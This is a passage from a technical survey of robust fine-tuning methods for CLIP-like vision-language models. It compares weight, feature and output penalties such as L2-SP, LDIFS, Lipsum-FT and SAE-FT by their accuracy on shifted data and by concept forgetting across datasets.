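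| Method | Distance | Clip art | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD | 0.48 | 79.9 | 41.8 |
| SPD | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

At the same distance of 0.34, SPD scored 4.1 points higher than L2-SP on shifted data. Across the SPD runs, distance and shifted accuracy were correlated at −0.96. The same calculation for the twelve L2-SP runs gives about +0.66, mainly because the strongest penalties stopped the model from learning the task. A model at a distance of 0.03 recognised only 27.3% of clip art, so it probably started without a working head and had little accuracy to preserve.

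Even the correlation for SPD is weak evidence that distance is the cause. Strengthening SPD changes which layers move and in what direction, as well as how far. It also tended to raise accuracy on clip art itself, so part of the gain on shifted data may come from a better fit to the task.

In ImageNet tests by Wortsman and colleagues, the L2 penalty did not match WiSE-FT at any penalty strength, which leads to the same conclusion. Varying the strength produces models at many distances from θ₀, so the advantage of WiSE-FT's averaged models must depend on where they lie in weight space as well as how far they have moved.

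The two-layer linear network f(x) = v<sup>⊤</sup>Bx shows why distance can mislead. Multiply B by a and divide v by a. Then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{a}\,v\right)^{\!\top}(aB)\,x = v^\top B x$$

and every prediction stays the same, although the weights may have moved a long way. If B = (1, 1)/√2 and v = √2, choosing a = 2 moves the weights by 1.22 without changing the function. Deep networks allow similar changes. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit, including its constant term, and halving the weights out of it has no effect on the output. In a Transformer, the same is true of doubling an attention layer's query weights and halving its key weights.

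Small movements can also do more harm than large ones. In the earlier example with two inputs and a head that starts at 0, these three solutions all fit the single training example exactly, but the correct weight on x₂ is 1:

| Solution | Distance from the start | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Closest possible fit | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 1.41 | 1.00 |

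The linear probe moves furthest from the pre-trained weights and is the only one of the three solutions that predicts correctly for x₂. The solution that L2-SP favours depends on which weights it penalises. A very weak penalty on all the weights would favour the solution closest to the pre-trained weights, which is the worst of the three. Penalising only the encoder's movement would favour the probe's solution, because the head could then grow freely.

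Another option is to penalize changes to influential parameters more heavily. Li and colleagues tested a version of L2-SP that multiplies each squared change by an estimate of the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to that parameter. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for learning tasks in sequence, uses the same penalty. The Fisher-weighted version preserved slightly more accuracy on the original task than plain L2-SP but was no better on the new one. The Fisher estimate describes the network at θ₀, so it becomes less reliable as the weights move away.

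## Keeping features and outputs close to the original model

How far a model's weights move is a poor guide to how much its predictions change, so several methods penalise changes in the model's features or outputs instead of restricting its weights directly. At each training step, these methods run the image through both the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original, then add a penalty on the difference between the two results to the training loss. In tests by Morelli and colleagues, the simplest such penalty made a training step only about 2% slower.

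| Method | What stays close to the original model | Images used for the penalty | Encoders trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 feature penalty | Final feature vector | Fine-tuning images | Image |
| LDIFS | Features from several layers | Fine-tuning images | Image |
| CAR-FT | Predicted context, such as style | Fine-tuning images | Image |
| Lipsum-FT | Similarity to random texts | Fine-tuning images | Image |
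| FRR-FT | Class scores | Altered fine-tuning images | Image |
| SAE-FT | Active units of a sparse autoencoder | Fine-tuning images | Image |
| DiVE | Positions of vectors relative to each other | Separate captioned images | Both |
| StarFT | Predictions on texts that name misleading cues | Fine-tuning images | Both |

FLYP and CaRot belong to the same family but are not in the table because their losses have no term involving the frozen original model. In the formulas below, g₀ is the original image encoder, g is the fine-tuned one, and Δ(x) = g(x) − g₀(x) is the change in image x's feature vector.

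### Features from one layer or several

The plainest version adds λ‖Δ(x)‖² to the cross-entropy loss. Morelli and colleagues use this L2 feature penalty as a baseline. LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to several layers at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi(x_i) - \Phi_0(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Φ(x) is a vector formed by joining the outputs of several encoder layers, and Φ₀(x) is the corresponding vector from the original encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues included the inner layers because preserving only the last layer's output did little to reduce concept forgetting in their experiments.

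The penalty uses only the images in the fine-tuning set, but it also limits changes to the features of other images. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT's satellite images, LDIFS kept the features of CIFAR photographs and German traffic signs close to their original values.

### Scores against texts

CAR-FT (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*) preserves CLIP's ability to recognize an image's context, which covers properties other than its class, including style, background and viewpoint. Mao, Chen and colleagues tested this ability on PACS, a dataset of art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Zero-shot CLIP classified the style correctly 82.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on class labels, its accuracy fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

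To prevent this, CAR-FT takes CLIP's 80 caption templates, such as "a sketch of a …", and averages the text vectors of each template over all classes. The averages form the columns of a matrix W<sub>ctx</sub>, which acts as a classifier of contexts:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\mathrm{ctx}}^\top g(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x)\,\Vert\,p(x)\big)$$

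Here p₀ is the original encoder's distribution over contexts, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the new distribution is from it. Mao and colleagues set α to 1. With CAR-FT, accuracy on the style test was 83.5%, slightly above the zero-shot model's. However, this test relies on the original text vectors, so the drop to 26.7% may partly reflect image vectors that no longer match them, even if the encoder still distinguishes the styles.

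The penalty leaves many changes to the features unconstrained. A softmax's output does not change when all its inputs rise by the same amount, so 80 templates impose at most 79 constraints on Δ. The features of ViT-B/16 have 512 dimensions, so at least 433 directions are unconstrained, apart from the effects of rescaling vectors to length one. When Mao and colleagues used seven randomly chosen templates instead of 80, average accuracy on five shifted sets fell only from 56.9% to 56.5%.

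Lipsum-FT replaces the templates with random strings of tokens, and the KL divergence with a squared difference. At each training step, Nam and colleagues draw 80 strings of eight tokens and use them to estimate the energy gap, the average squared change in an image's similarity to random texts. The penalty is half this gap. Averaged over all possible strings *s*, it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta(x)^\top C\,\Delta(x), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(s)h(s)^\top\big]$$

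The penalty is therefore larger for changes along directions in which text vectors are large. Suppose the features had two dimensions and C were diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1. For a change of length 0.1, the penalty would be 0.0045 along the first axis and 0.0005 along the second, while ‖Δ‖² would be 0.01 for both. Nam and colleagues consider this weighting an advantage over the L2 feature penalty, because it lets the encoder adapt where doing so does not affect the match with text.

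They also tested each of the two changes to CAR-FT separately. CAR-FT reached 43.7% on ImageNet-A. Replacing the KL divergence with squared differences raised this to 49.2%, replacing the fixed templates with random texts raised it to 48.4%, and making both changes raised it to 49.9%. Either change alone gave most of the gain. Varying the number of random texts from 10 to 320 hardly affected the results. Texts of one token or 32 tokens worked slightly less well than texts of eight.

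### Class scores on altered images

Yuan and colleagues argue that robustness depends on the function a model computes, and that distances between weights, features or logits (the class scores before the softmax) are imperfect substitutes for distance in "function space". They define the squared distance between two models as the average squared difference between their outputs:

$$\lVert f - f_0 \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|f(x) - f_0(x)|^2\,\big]$$

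They would like to measure it on shifted images, which are not available during fine-tuning. Their method, FRR-FT, approximates them with RandAugment, a procedure that applies randomly chosen alterations to training images. With x̃ for the altered version of x, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_1\,|f(\tilde x) - f_0(\tilde x)|^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

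averaged over the batch. The first penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. The second has nothing to do with the original model: it asks the fine-tuned model to make the same prediction for an image before and after alteration.

If f returns class scores, the first penalty is the squared difference between logits. With the head held at W₀, it would be Δ(x̃)<sup>⊤</sup>W₀W₀<sup>⊤</sup>Δ(x̃), which has the same form as Lipsum-FT's penalty with class names in place of random texts. "Function space" therefore differs from logit space mainly in the images used to measure the distance. The choice of images could well matter, because a model can keep its outputs on clean photographs and change them on other pictures. But the distance on altered photographs may be a poor guide to how the model treats sketches.

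In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning reached 76.2% on ImageNet and 45.4% on shifted data. Using only the second penalty, which discourages inconsistent predictions, raised these to 78.6% and 48.5% and accounted for most of the gain on ImageNet. Adding the first penalty, which uses the original model as a reference, brought FRR-FT to 78.8% on ImageNet and 52.2% on shifted data, where the zero-shot model scored 49.8%. Testing whether the altered images matter for the first penalty would require applying it to unaltered images with everything else unchanged.

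### Keeping the pre-training objective

FLYP, short for "Fine-tune Like You Pre-train", keeps CLIP's contrastive loss in place of cross-entropy and trains both encoders. The caption t<sub>i</sub> for image x<sub>i</sub> contains its class name, as in "a photo of a dog". For a batch of B images, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle g(x_i),h(t_i)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle g(x_i),h(t_k)\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle g(x_i),h(t_i)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle g(x_k),h(t_i)\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

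where the constant τ scales the similarities. The loss keeps images and texts aligned for the fine-tuning classes, but both encoders can drift together, and nothing in it ties them to their original state.

CaRot adds self-distillation, which trains the model to match the outputs of a running average of its own weights, using one KL divergence for each encoder. The average starts near the original model and gradually follows the fine-tuned one, so it slows drift from the original but doesn't limit how far the model can move. Another term raises the smallest singular value of a covariance matrix for the reference data, which discourages features that vary in only a few directions.

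StarFT adds a term to FLYP's loss that compares the fine-tuned model with the original zero-shot model. A language model writes texts that mention spurious cues, which often accompany a class without defining it. The added term keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions for these texts close to the zero-shot model's, so that fine-tuning does not make the model rely more on such cues.

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, build on FLYP in another way. Their method, DiVE, allows vectors to move as long as they all move by the same amount. For an image x and its caption t, the difference vectors are

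$$u = g(x) - g_0(x), \qquad v = h(t) - h_0(t)$$

If every vector moves by the same m, then (a + m) − (b + m) = a − b for any two of them, and their relative positions stay as they were. DiVE measures the movement on CC3M, a separate set of three million captioned images, and adds two penalties to FLYP's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FLYP}} + \lambda\Big(\overline{\lVert u - m\rVert^2 + \lVert v - m\rVert^2} + \overline{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}\Big)$$

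The bars denote averages over a batch, and m is a running average of the difference vectors from past batches. The first penalty keeps all movements equal, and the second keeps each image's movement matched to that of its caption.

CLIP's vectors all have length one, so they can hardly all move by exactly the same vector m unless m is zero. If a and a + m both have length one, then ⟨a, m⟩ = −‖m‖²/2. With a nonzero m, this would have to hold for every image and caption, so all the original vectors would have to lie in one hyperplane. Consistent with this, Suzuki and colleagues report difference vectors with an average length between 0.0001 and 0.001.

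Even so, DiVE did better than SnD, a continual-learning method that penalizes any change in image vectors on the same captioned data. Averaged over the usual five shifted versions of ImageNet, DiVE scored 63.2%, SnD 60.7% and FLYP 59.5%. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the lead over SnD to DiVE's greater flexibility. SnD also leaves the text encoder unconstrained, and at the penalty strength they used, it preserved the original geometry less well. The correlation between pairwise distances before and after fine-tuning was 0.847 with SnD and 0.981 with DiVE. Strengthening SnD's penalty raised the correlation but severely lowered ImageNet accuracy, which supports their explanation.

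Part of the gain comes from the captioned images. DiVE's average fell to 60.6% with 8,000 of them instead of three million, and was 62.3% with 118,000. ARF, which trains on CC3M with an additional contrastive loss, reached 61.3%, so the penalties also contribute.

### Units from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks a model's internal vectors into parts that people can interpret more easily. The single numbers in a CLIP feature vector rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in the feature space instead, and that there can be far more of them than dimensions because each image contains only a few. An SAE searches for such directions. For a feature vector r, the version that Morelli and colleagues use computes

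$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e r), \qquad \tilde r = W_d s$$

With ViT-B/16, W<sub>e</sub> turns the 512 numbers in r into 2,048, and TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the others to zero. W<sub>d</sub> then produces r̃, a copy of r, as a weighted sum of 16 of the columns of W<sub>d</sub>. Training makes r̃ as close to r as possible. The 2,048 entries of *s* are called units here, to distinguish them from the encoder's own features. After training, a unit often responds to something recognisable, such as schooners or pirate ships.

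For SAE-FT, Morelli and colleagues first train an SAE on the zero-shot model's features of the fine-tuning images, then freeze it. Let Δs be the change in the units for an image, and let m<sub>k</sub> be 1 if unit k was active in the original model and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{res}}\lVert \Delta - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{add}}}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k|$$

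with p = 2,048. The first term asks that the SAE account for the change in the features, and the second charges for units that were inactive before. Since exactly 16 units are active for every image, the cheapest way to adapt is to keep the same 16 and change their strengths.

For example, the zero-shot model labels a picture of a pirate ship "schooner". In that model, the schooner unit is the most active and the pirate-ship unit is second. SAE-FT reverses the order, which corrects the label, and the schooner unit stays active.

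The first term restricts changes by allowing only a few active units per image. Morelli and colleagues describe it as confining changes to the span of the SAE's directions, but W<sub>d</sub> has four times as many columns as dimensions, so it probably spans the whole feature space and its span alone excludes little.

### How far the features drift

Morelli and colleagues extended their centred kernel alignment (CKA) comparison to models trained with a feature penalty. They also applied the zero-shot model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) to each model's features on ImageNet's test images. "Unexplained variance" is the SAE's squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the features, and "shared units" is the average fraction of active SAE units that a model shares with the zero-shot model.

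| Model | CKA with zero-shot | Unexplained variance | Shared units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 feature penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Rotations don't affect CKA, so the value of 0.40 means fine-tuning changed how images lie relative to each other. The unit counts are harder to interpret. An unexplained variance above 1 means the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned features less accurately than their average would. Its units no longer fit the model, and a rotation alone could cause that. The encoder may still represent many of the original concepts in new directions, although Morelli and colleagues interpret the value of 0.19 as a loss of about 80% of them.

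The L2 feature penalty leaves the arrangement of images almost unchanged but changes a third of the active units. SAE-FT keeps more units but changes their relative strengths. The entropy of the unit activations, which is lower when a few units dominate, was 2.63 for the zero-shot model, 2.60 with the L2 penalty and 2.36 with SAE-FT.

Greater similarity to the original model does not always bring greater robustness. WiSE-FT and the L2 penalty have almost the same accuracy on shifted data (64.4% and 64.5%), although their CKA values are 0.83 and 1.00.

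### Which distance matters

In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, LDIFS moved the model's weights further from the original than L2-SP did, which penalises weight distance directly, but it moved the features less than any other method they tested. Models fine-tuned with LDIFS also forgot less about other datasets in most of their comparisons, so feature distance was a better guide to forgetting than weight distance in these experiments.

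The best comparison of accuracy on shifted data comes from Nam and colleagues, who trained ViT-B/16 with several penalties using the same training recipe and averaged five runs of each. One of their baselines replaces the final weights with a moving average of the weights that starts at the original model. Another, knowledge distillation, adds a penalty that keeps the class probabilities close to the zero-shot model's. "Shifted" is the average of four test sets, calculated from the individual scores.

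| Method | Kept close to the original | DomainNet, reference | DomainNet, shifted | ImageNet, reference | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | Weights | 88.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Moving average | Weights | 88.9 | 58.0 | 83.0 | 58.0 |
| Knowledge distillation | Class probabilities | 88.6 | 56.3 | 83.1 | 59.6 |
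| CAR-FT | Context probabilities | 88.9 | 56.7 | 83.2 | 59.4 |
| Lipsum-FT | Similarity to random texts | 89.0 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 62.7 |

On ImageNet, every output penalty outperformed the two methods that act on weights. On DomainNet, however, the moving average of weights beat both knowledge distillation and CAR-FT, so preserving outputs is not always more effective. Only Lipsum-FT exceeded the zero-shot model on shifted data by a clear margin, and only on ImageNet.

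To compare the spaces directly, Yuan and colleagues perturbed the pre-trained CLIP model in ten random directions in each of four spaces (weights, features, logits and functions) and measured accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Each perturbation was 2% of the norm of the parameters, according to the caption of their main figure. Accuracy hardly changed after perturbations in function space but could fall sharply after those in the other three spaces. They take this as evidence that distance in function space reflects robustness best.

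The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. A perturbation of 0.1 in weight space is not comparable to one of 0.1 in function space, because the two distances measure different things. The appendix also gives different sizes, 0.0004 for weights and between 0.1 and 1.0 for the other three spaces. A small function distance means by definition that the outputs have barely changed, so accuracy should be stable. If f returns logits, shifting the logits of every image by 0.5 also moves the model by 0.5 in function space, so the sharp contrast between logit space and function space must come from how Yuan and colleagues constructed or scaled the perturbations. Fine-tuning also does not move a model in random directions.

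The gains from penalised fine-tuning and from averaging with the original model partly overlap. In Nam and colleagues' ImageNet runs, WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data from 57.1% to 63.5%. Applied to Lipsum-FT, it added at most 1.2 points, to a best score of 63.9%. Even without averaging, Lipsum-FT achieved most of the same gain and kept more accuracy on ImageNet, with 83.3% compared with 80.9% for WiSE-FT at α = 0.5. For CAR-FT, Mao and colleagues found that averaging raised accuracy over five shifted sets from 56.9% to 58.9% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.3% to 82.1%.

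### A near tie on shifted ImageNet

Morelli and colleagues bring together the widest set of results for ViT-B/16.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 60.6 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
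| CaRot | 83.1 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 63.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 64.4 |
| L2 feature penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 ± 0.1 |

The printed average for CaRot is 63.7, but its four scores average 63.4. Morelli and colleagues trained only the last two models in the table. They took the WiSE-FT scores from Wortsman and colleagues, and the scores for ordinary fine-tuning, FLYP, CAR-FT, CaRot and StarFT from the paper that introduced StarFT.

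The four leading methods are within 0.2 points of each other on shifted data, too close to rank across different training runs. They lead WiSE-FT more clearly on ImageNet itself, by a little over one point. FLYP beats ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.5 points on shifted data, so keeping the pre-training objective is not enough to preserve most of the robustness.

The choice of units also makes little difference here. An L1 penalty on Δ averaged 64.3%, and a penalty that confines changes to 16 principal components of the original features averaged 64.5%. Morelli and colleagues describe SAE-FT's gain over these simpler penalties as marginal and consider interpretable changes its main benefit. The method is sensitive to the SAE's design. Increasing the number of active units from 16 to 32, with the penalty strengths unchanged, reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 72.0% on ImageNet-R and from 52.6% to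 46.3% on ImageNet-A.

The methods' results are just as close on larger and newer models. On ViT-L/14, the average over the four sets was 75.8% for WiSE-FT, 76.0% for SAE-FT and 76.2% for StarFT. On SigLIP 2, SAE-FT reached 73.0% and WiSE-FT 72.8%.

Morelli and colleagues' comparison leaves out three methods. The papers that proposed them report averages on the same four sets of 64.7% for DiVE, 63.0% for FRR-FT and 62.7% for Lipsum-FT. Suzuki and colleagues state that the CLIP model they used for DiVE was trained on LAION-400M, but its zero-shot scores on ImageNet and the four sets are identical to those of OpenAI's model, so DiVE probably started from OpenAI's model.

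Comparing such figures across papers is risky because the same method can score very differently depending on who runs it. The next table gives the average for ViT-B/16 on the four shifted sets, recalculated from the individual scores each paper reports.

| Method | Mao | Nam | Yuan | Suzuki | Morelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.0 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
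| FLYP | – | – | 56.3 | 60.7 | 60.6 |
| CAR-FT | 63.0 | 59.4 | 59.3 | – | 62.5 |
| Lipsum-FT | – | 62.7 | 54.6 | – | – |
| CaRot | – | – | 58.4 | – | 63.4 |

The zero-shot results agree almost perfectly across papers, so the test sets and captions did not cause the five-point difference for ordinary fine-tuning or the eight-point difference for Lipsum-FT. In Yuan and colleagues' rerun, Lipsum-FT lost its whole advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. They used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times that of Nam and colleagues, and the penalty may have been too weak to preserve the features at that rate. The lost advantage makes their table a poor basis for ranking the methods, although their own method scores highest in it.

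Penalty strength can affect results as much as the choice of distance. L2-SP scored 57.3% on shifted data in Nam and colleagues' experiments and 62.4% in Yuan and colleagues'. But Yuan and colleagues' model reached only 75.5% on ImageNet, over seven points below Nam and colleagues', so the stronger penalty improved robustness by preventing much of the fine-tuning.

### Camera traps and satellite images

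On iWildCam and FMoW, the zero-shot model is weak, so keeping its features could hurt performance. Morelli and colleagues report these results for ViT-B/16, with macro F1 for iWildCam and worst-region accuracy for FMoW's shifted data. Here too, they copied the baseline results, except those for the L2 penalty and WiSE-FT. For WiSE-FT, they chose the best α for each dataset. The rows are sorted by shifted iWildCam score.

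| Method | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted | FMoW, reference | FMoW, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-FT | 49.6 ± 0.2 | 38.1 ± 1.6 | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.5 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 |
| CAR-FT | 45.8 | 37.0 | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| L2 feature penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
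| CaRot | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9 | 26.8 |

Most penalties don't reduce performance on these datasets, and several improve it a little. On FMoW, the L2 penalty and SAE-FT both score 2.6 points above ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data. On iWildCam, SAE-FT leads the L2 penalty by 3.4 points. Morelli and colleagues attribute this lead to SAE-FT's greater freedom to change the strengths of existing units, which matters more when the zero-shot model needs a lot of adaptation. The lead is only suggestive, because the standard deviation is 1.6 points over three runs.

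CaRot, which did well on ImageNet, loses 13 points on FMoW's shifted data and 17 on its reference data. Yuan and colleagues also found it far below ordinary fine-tuning on FMoW, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the loss. DiVE, by contrast, outperformed FLYP on both iWildCam and FMoW in Suzuki and colleagues' experiments. On iWildCam, it scored 53.1 on the reference data and 37.2 on the shifted data, compared with 52.2 and 35.6 for FLYP. On FMoW, it scored about one point higher than FLYP on each.

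FRR-FT's gain on iWildCam depends heavily on the baseline. With ViT-B/16, Yuan and colleagues report an F1 score on shifted data of 39.3 for FRR-FT and 22.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, a lead of 17 points. Morelli and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning baseline scores 35.6, which would cut the lead to under four points. With ViT-L/14, Yuan and colleagues' baseline was much stronger, scoring 45.4 on shifted data compared with 43.4 for FRR-FT.

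## Whether feature-preserving methods transfer better to other datasets

Methods that keep a model's features close to those of the pre-trained model transfer better to other datasets than ordinary fine-tuning does. They mostly match the zero-shot model's accuracy or fall slightly below it. The few clear gains over it come mainly from two related datasets of digits and traffic signs, or from tests whose classes overlap with the training classes.

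### Linear probes after ten fine-tuning runs

Mukhoti and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 separately on each of ten datasets, then fitted new linear probes on the others. Δ<sub>LP</sub> is the change in probe accuracy relative to the original encoder, so negative values mean concept forgetting. L2-SP penalises weight distance, and LDIFS penalises changes to features from several layers. In the table, "text" runs started from the head built from class names, and "probe" runs started from a fitted linear probe. Each cell is the average Δ<sub>LP</sub>, in percentage points, over the datasets not used for fine-tuning.

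| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary, text | Ordinary, probe (LP-FT) | L2-SP, text | L2-SP, probe | LDIFS, text | LDIFS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | −1.56 | −0.63 | −1.07 | +0.47 | −0.36 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.60 | −0.81 | +1.04 | +1.16 | +1.03 | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.96 | −0.11 | +0.65 | +1.03 | +0.82 | +0.86 |
| DTD | −3.01 | −1.76 | −3.71 | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.53 |
| EuroSAT | −5.72 | −3.75 | −2.58 | −0.85 | +0.92 | +1.32 |
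| GTSRB | −5.90 | −0.94 | −3.05 | +1.18 | +1.07 | +1.27 |
| MNIST | −8.76 | −6.02 | −2.93 | +1.49 | +1.80 | +2.64 |
| RESISC45 | −3.79 | −2.27 | −0.91 | +0.66 | +0.41 | +0.90 |
| SVHN | −11.12 | −8.73 | −2.78 | −2.11 | −0.68 | −0.29 |
| ImageNet | −1.26 | −0.87 | −0.24 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.35 |
| **Average** | **−4.37** | **−2.59** | **−1.56** | **+0.29** | **+0.53** | **+0.86** |

Ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting every time, most of all after training on digits. LDIFS with a probed head has the best score in eight of the ten rows. L2-SP with a probed head beats it on Stanford Cars and CIFAR-100 and has a positive score in seven rows, so penalizing changes to the weights can also prevent most forgetting. The LDIFS figure for Stanford Cars may be a misprint, since the individual results in the same paper average +0.15.

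L2-SP loses more accuracy than LDIFS on the dataset used for fine-tuning. On GTSRB, L2-SP reached 95.0%, compared with 97.8% for LDIFS and 98.5% for ordinary fine-tuning from the text head. Its error rate was more than twice that of LDIFS. Over all ten datasets, L2-SP averaged 90.7%, LDIFS 91.7% and ordinary fine-tuning from the text head 91.9%. LDIFS with the text head averaged 92.0%, so it did not reduce average accuracy.

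The starting head accounts for part of the benefit. Replacing the text head with a probed one raises the average Δ<sub>LP</sub> by 1.8 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9 for L2-SP, but only 0.3 for LDIFS. Comparing LDIFS from a probed head with ordinary fine-tuning from a text head therefore mixes the effect of the head with that of the training method. When both start from the same probed head, LDIFS still scores 3.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

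FLYP, which keeps CLIP's contrastive training objective, averaged −5.1 and caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Training with the original objective on a narrow dataset evidently does not protect the pre-trained features.

### Gains on digits and traffic signs

When grouped by test set, the individual results don't show the general improvement in features for other datasets that the positive averages suggest. For each test set, the next table averages Δ<sub>LP</sub> over the eight fine-tuning sets other than ImageNet.

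| Test set | Ordinary, text | L2-SP, probe | LDIFS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | +1.8 | +2.7 | +4.8 |
| GTSRB | −2.4 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| Average of the other seven | −6.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Outside SVHN and GTSRB, LDIFS changed probe accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Most of its six-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning comes from preserving what the encoder could already do.

The largest gain is 16.8 points on SVHN after training on MNIST. Both datasets have the ten digits as classes, so this tests familiar classes in different images. Excluding SVHN, LDIFS's average change after training on MNIST drops from +2.64 to +0.63 points. Several other gains on SVHN and GTSRB came after training on the CIFAR datasets, which share no classes with them. All these datasets consist largely of small images, so fine-tuning on one may adapt CLIP to low resolution, but Mukhoti and colleagues did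 not test this explanation.

Preserving features can also block useful learning. Training on GTSRB raised probe accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, by 16.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning but by only 5.9 with the LDIFS penalty. However, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other datasets, including by 19.8 points on CIFAR-100.

### Class names compared with probes

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested each encoder with classifiers built from the original text vectors. The table shows both measures, averaged over eight other datasets, after fine-tuning on EuroSAT and SVHN.

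| Method | EuroSAT, class names | EuroSAT, probe | SVHN, class names | SVHN, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, text | −14.9 | −5.7 | −23.4 | −11.1 |
| L2-SP, probe | −0.8 | −0.9 | −11.8 | −2.1 |
| LDIFS, probe | +2.1 | +1.3 | −2.7 | −0.3 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy drops more than twice as much with class names as with probes. The gap is clearest on RESISC45, a dataset of aerial scenes. After training on EuroSAT, the class-name classifier lost 28.4 points on RESISC45, while a newly trained probe lost only 2.2. The features still separated the classes but no longer matched the text vectors. Feature preservation therefore matters most to users who rely on class names and have no labels for the new task.

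After fine-tuning on SVHN, L2-SP and LDIFS also differ much more in class-name accuracy than in probe accuracy. L2-SP's average includes a gain of 11.4 points on MNIST, which has the same classes as SVHN. Without MNIST, the average change is −15.1 points for L2-SP and −5.9 for LDIFS. LDIFS therefore did not preserve class-name accuracy on unrelated data, even though its average change in probe accuracy was close to zero.

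### Other encoders and repeated fine-tuning

Similar forgetting occurs in models trained without text. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned nine encoders on ImageNet and fitted probes on DTD, EuroSAT, GTSRB, RESISC45 and SVHN. The encoders included FLAVA, another image–text model; DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3; and masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 and MAE started with a random head because these models have no text encoder.

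| Encoder | Ordinary | L2-SP, probe | LDIFS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | −4.01 | −1.54 | −0.11 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | −3.02 | −0.88 | +0.10 |
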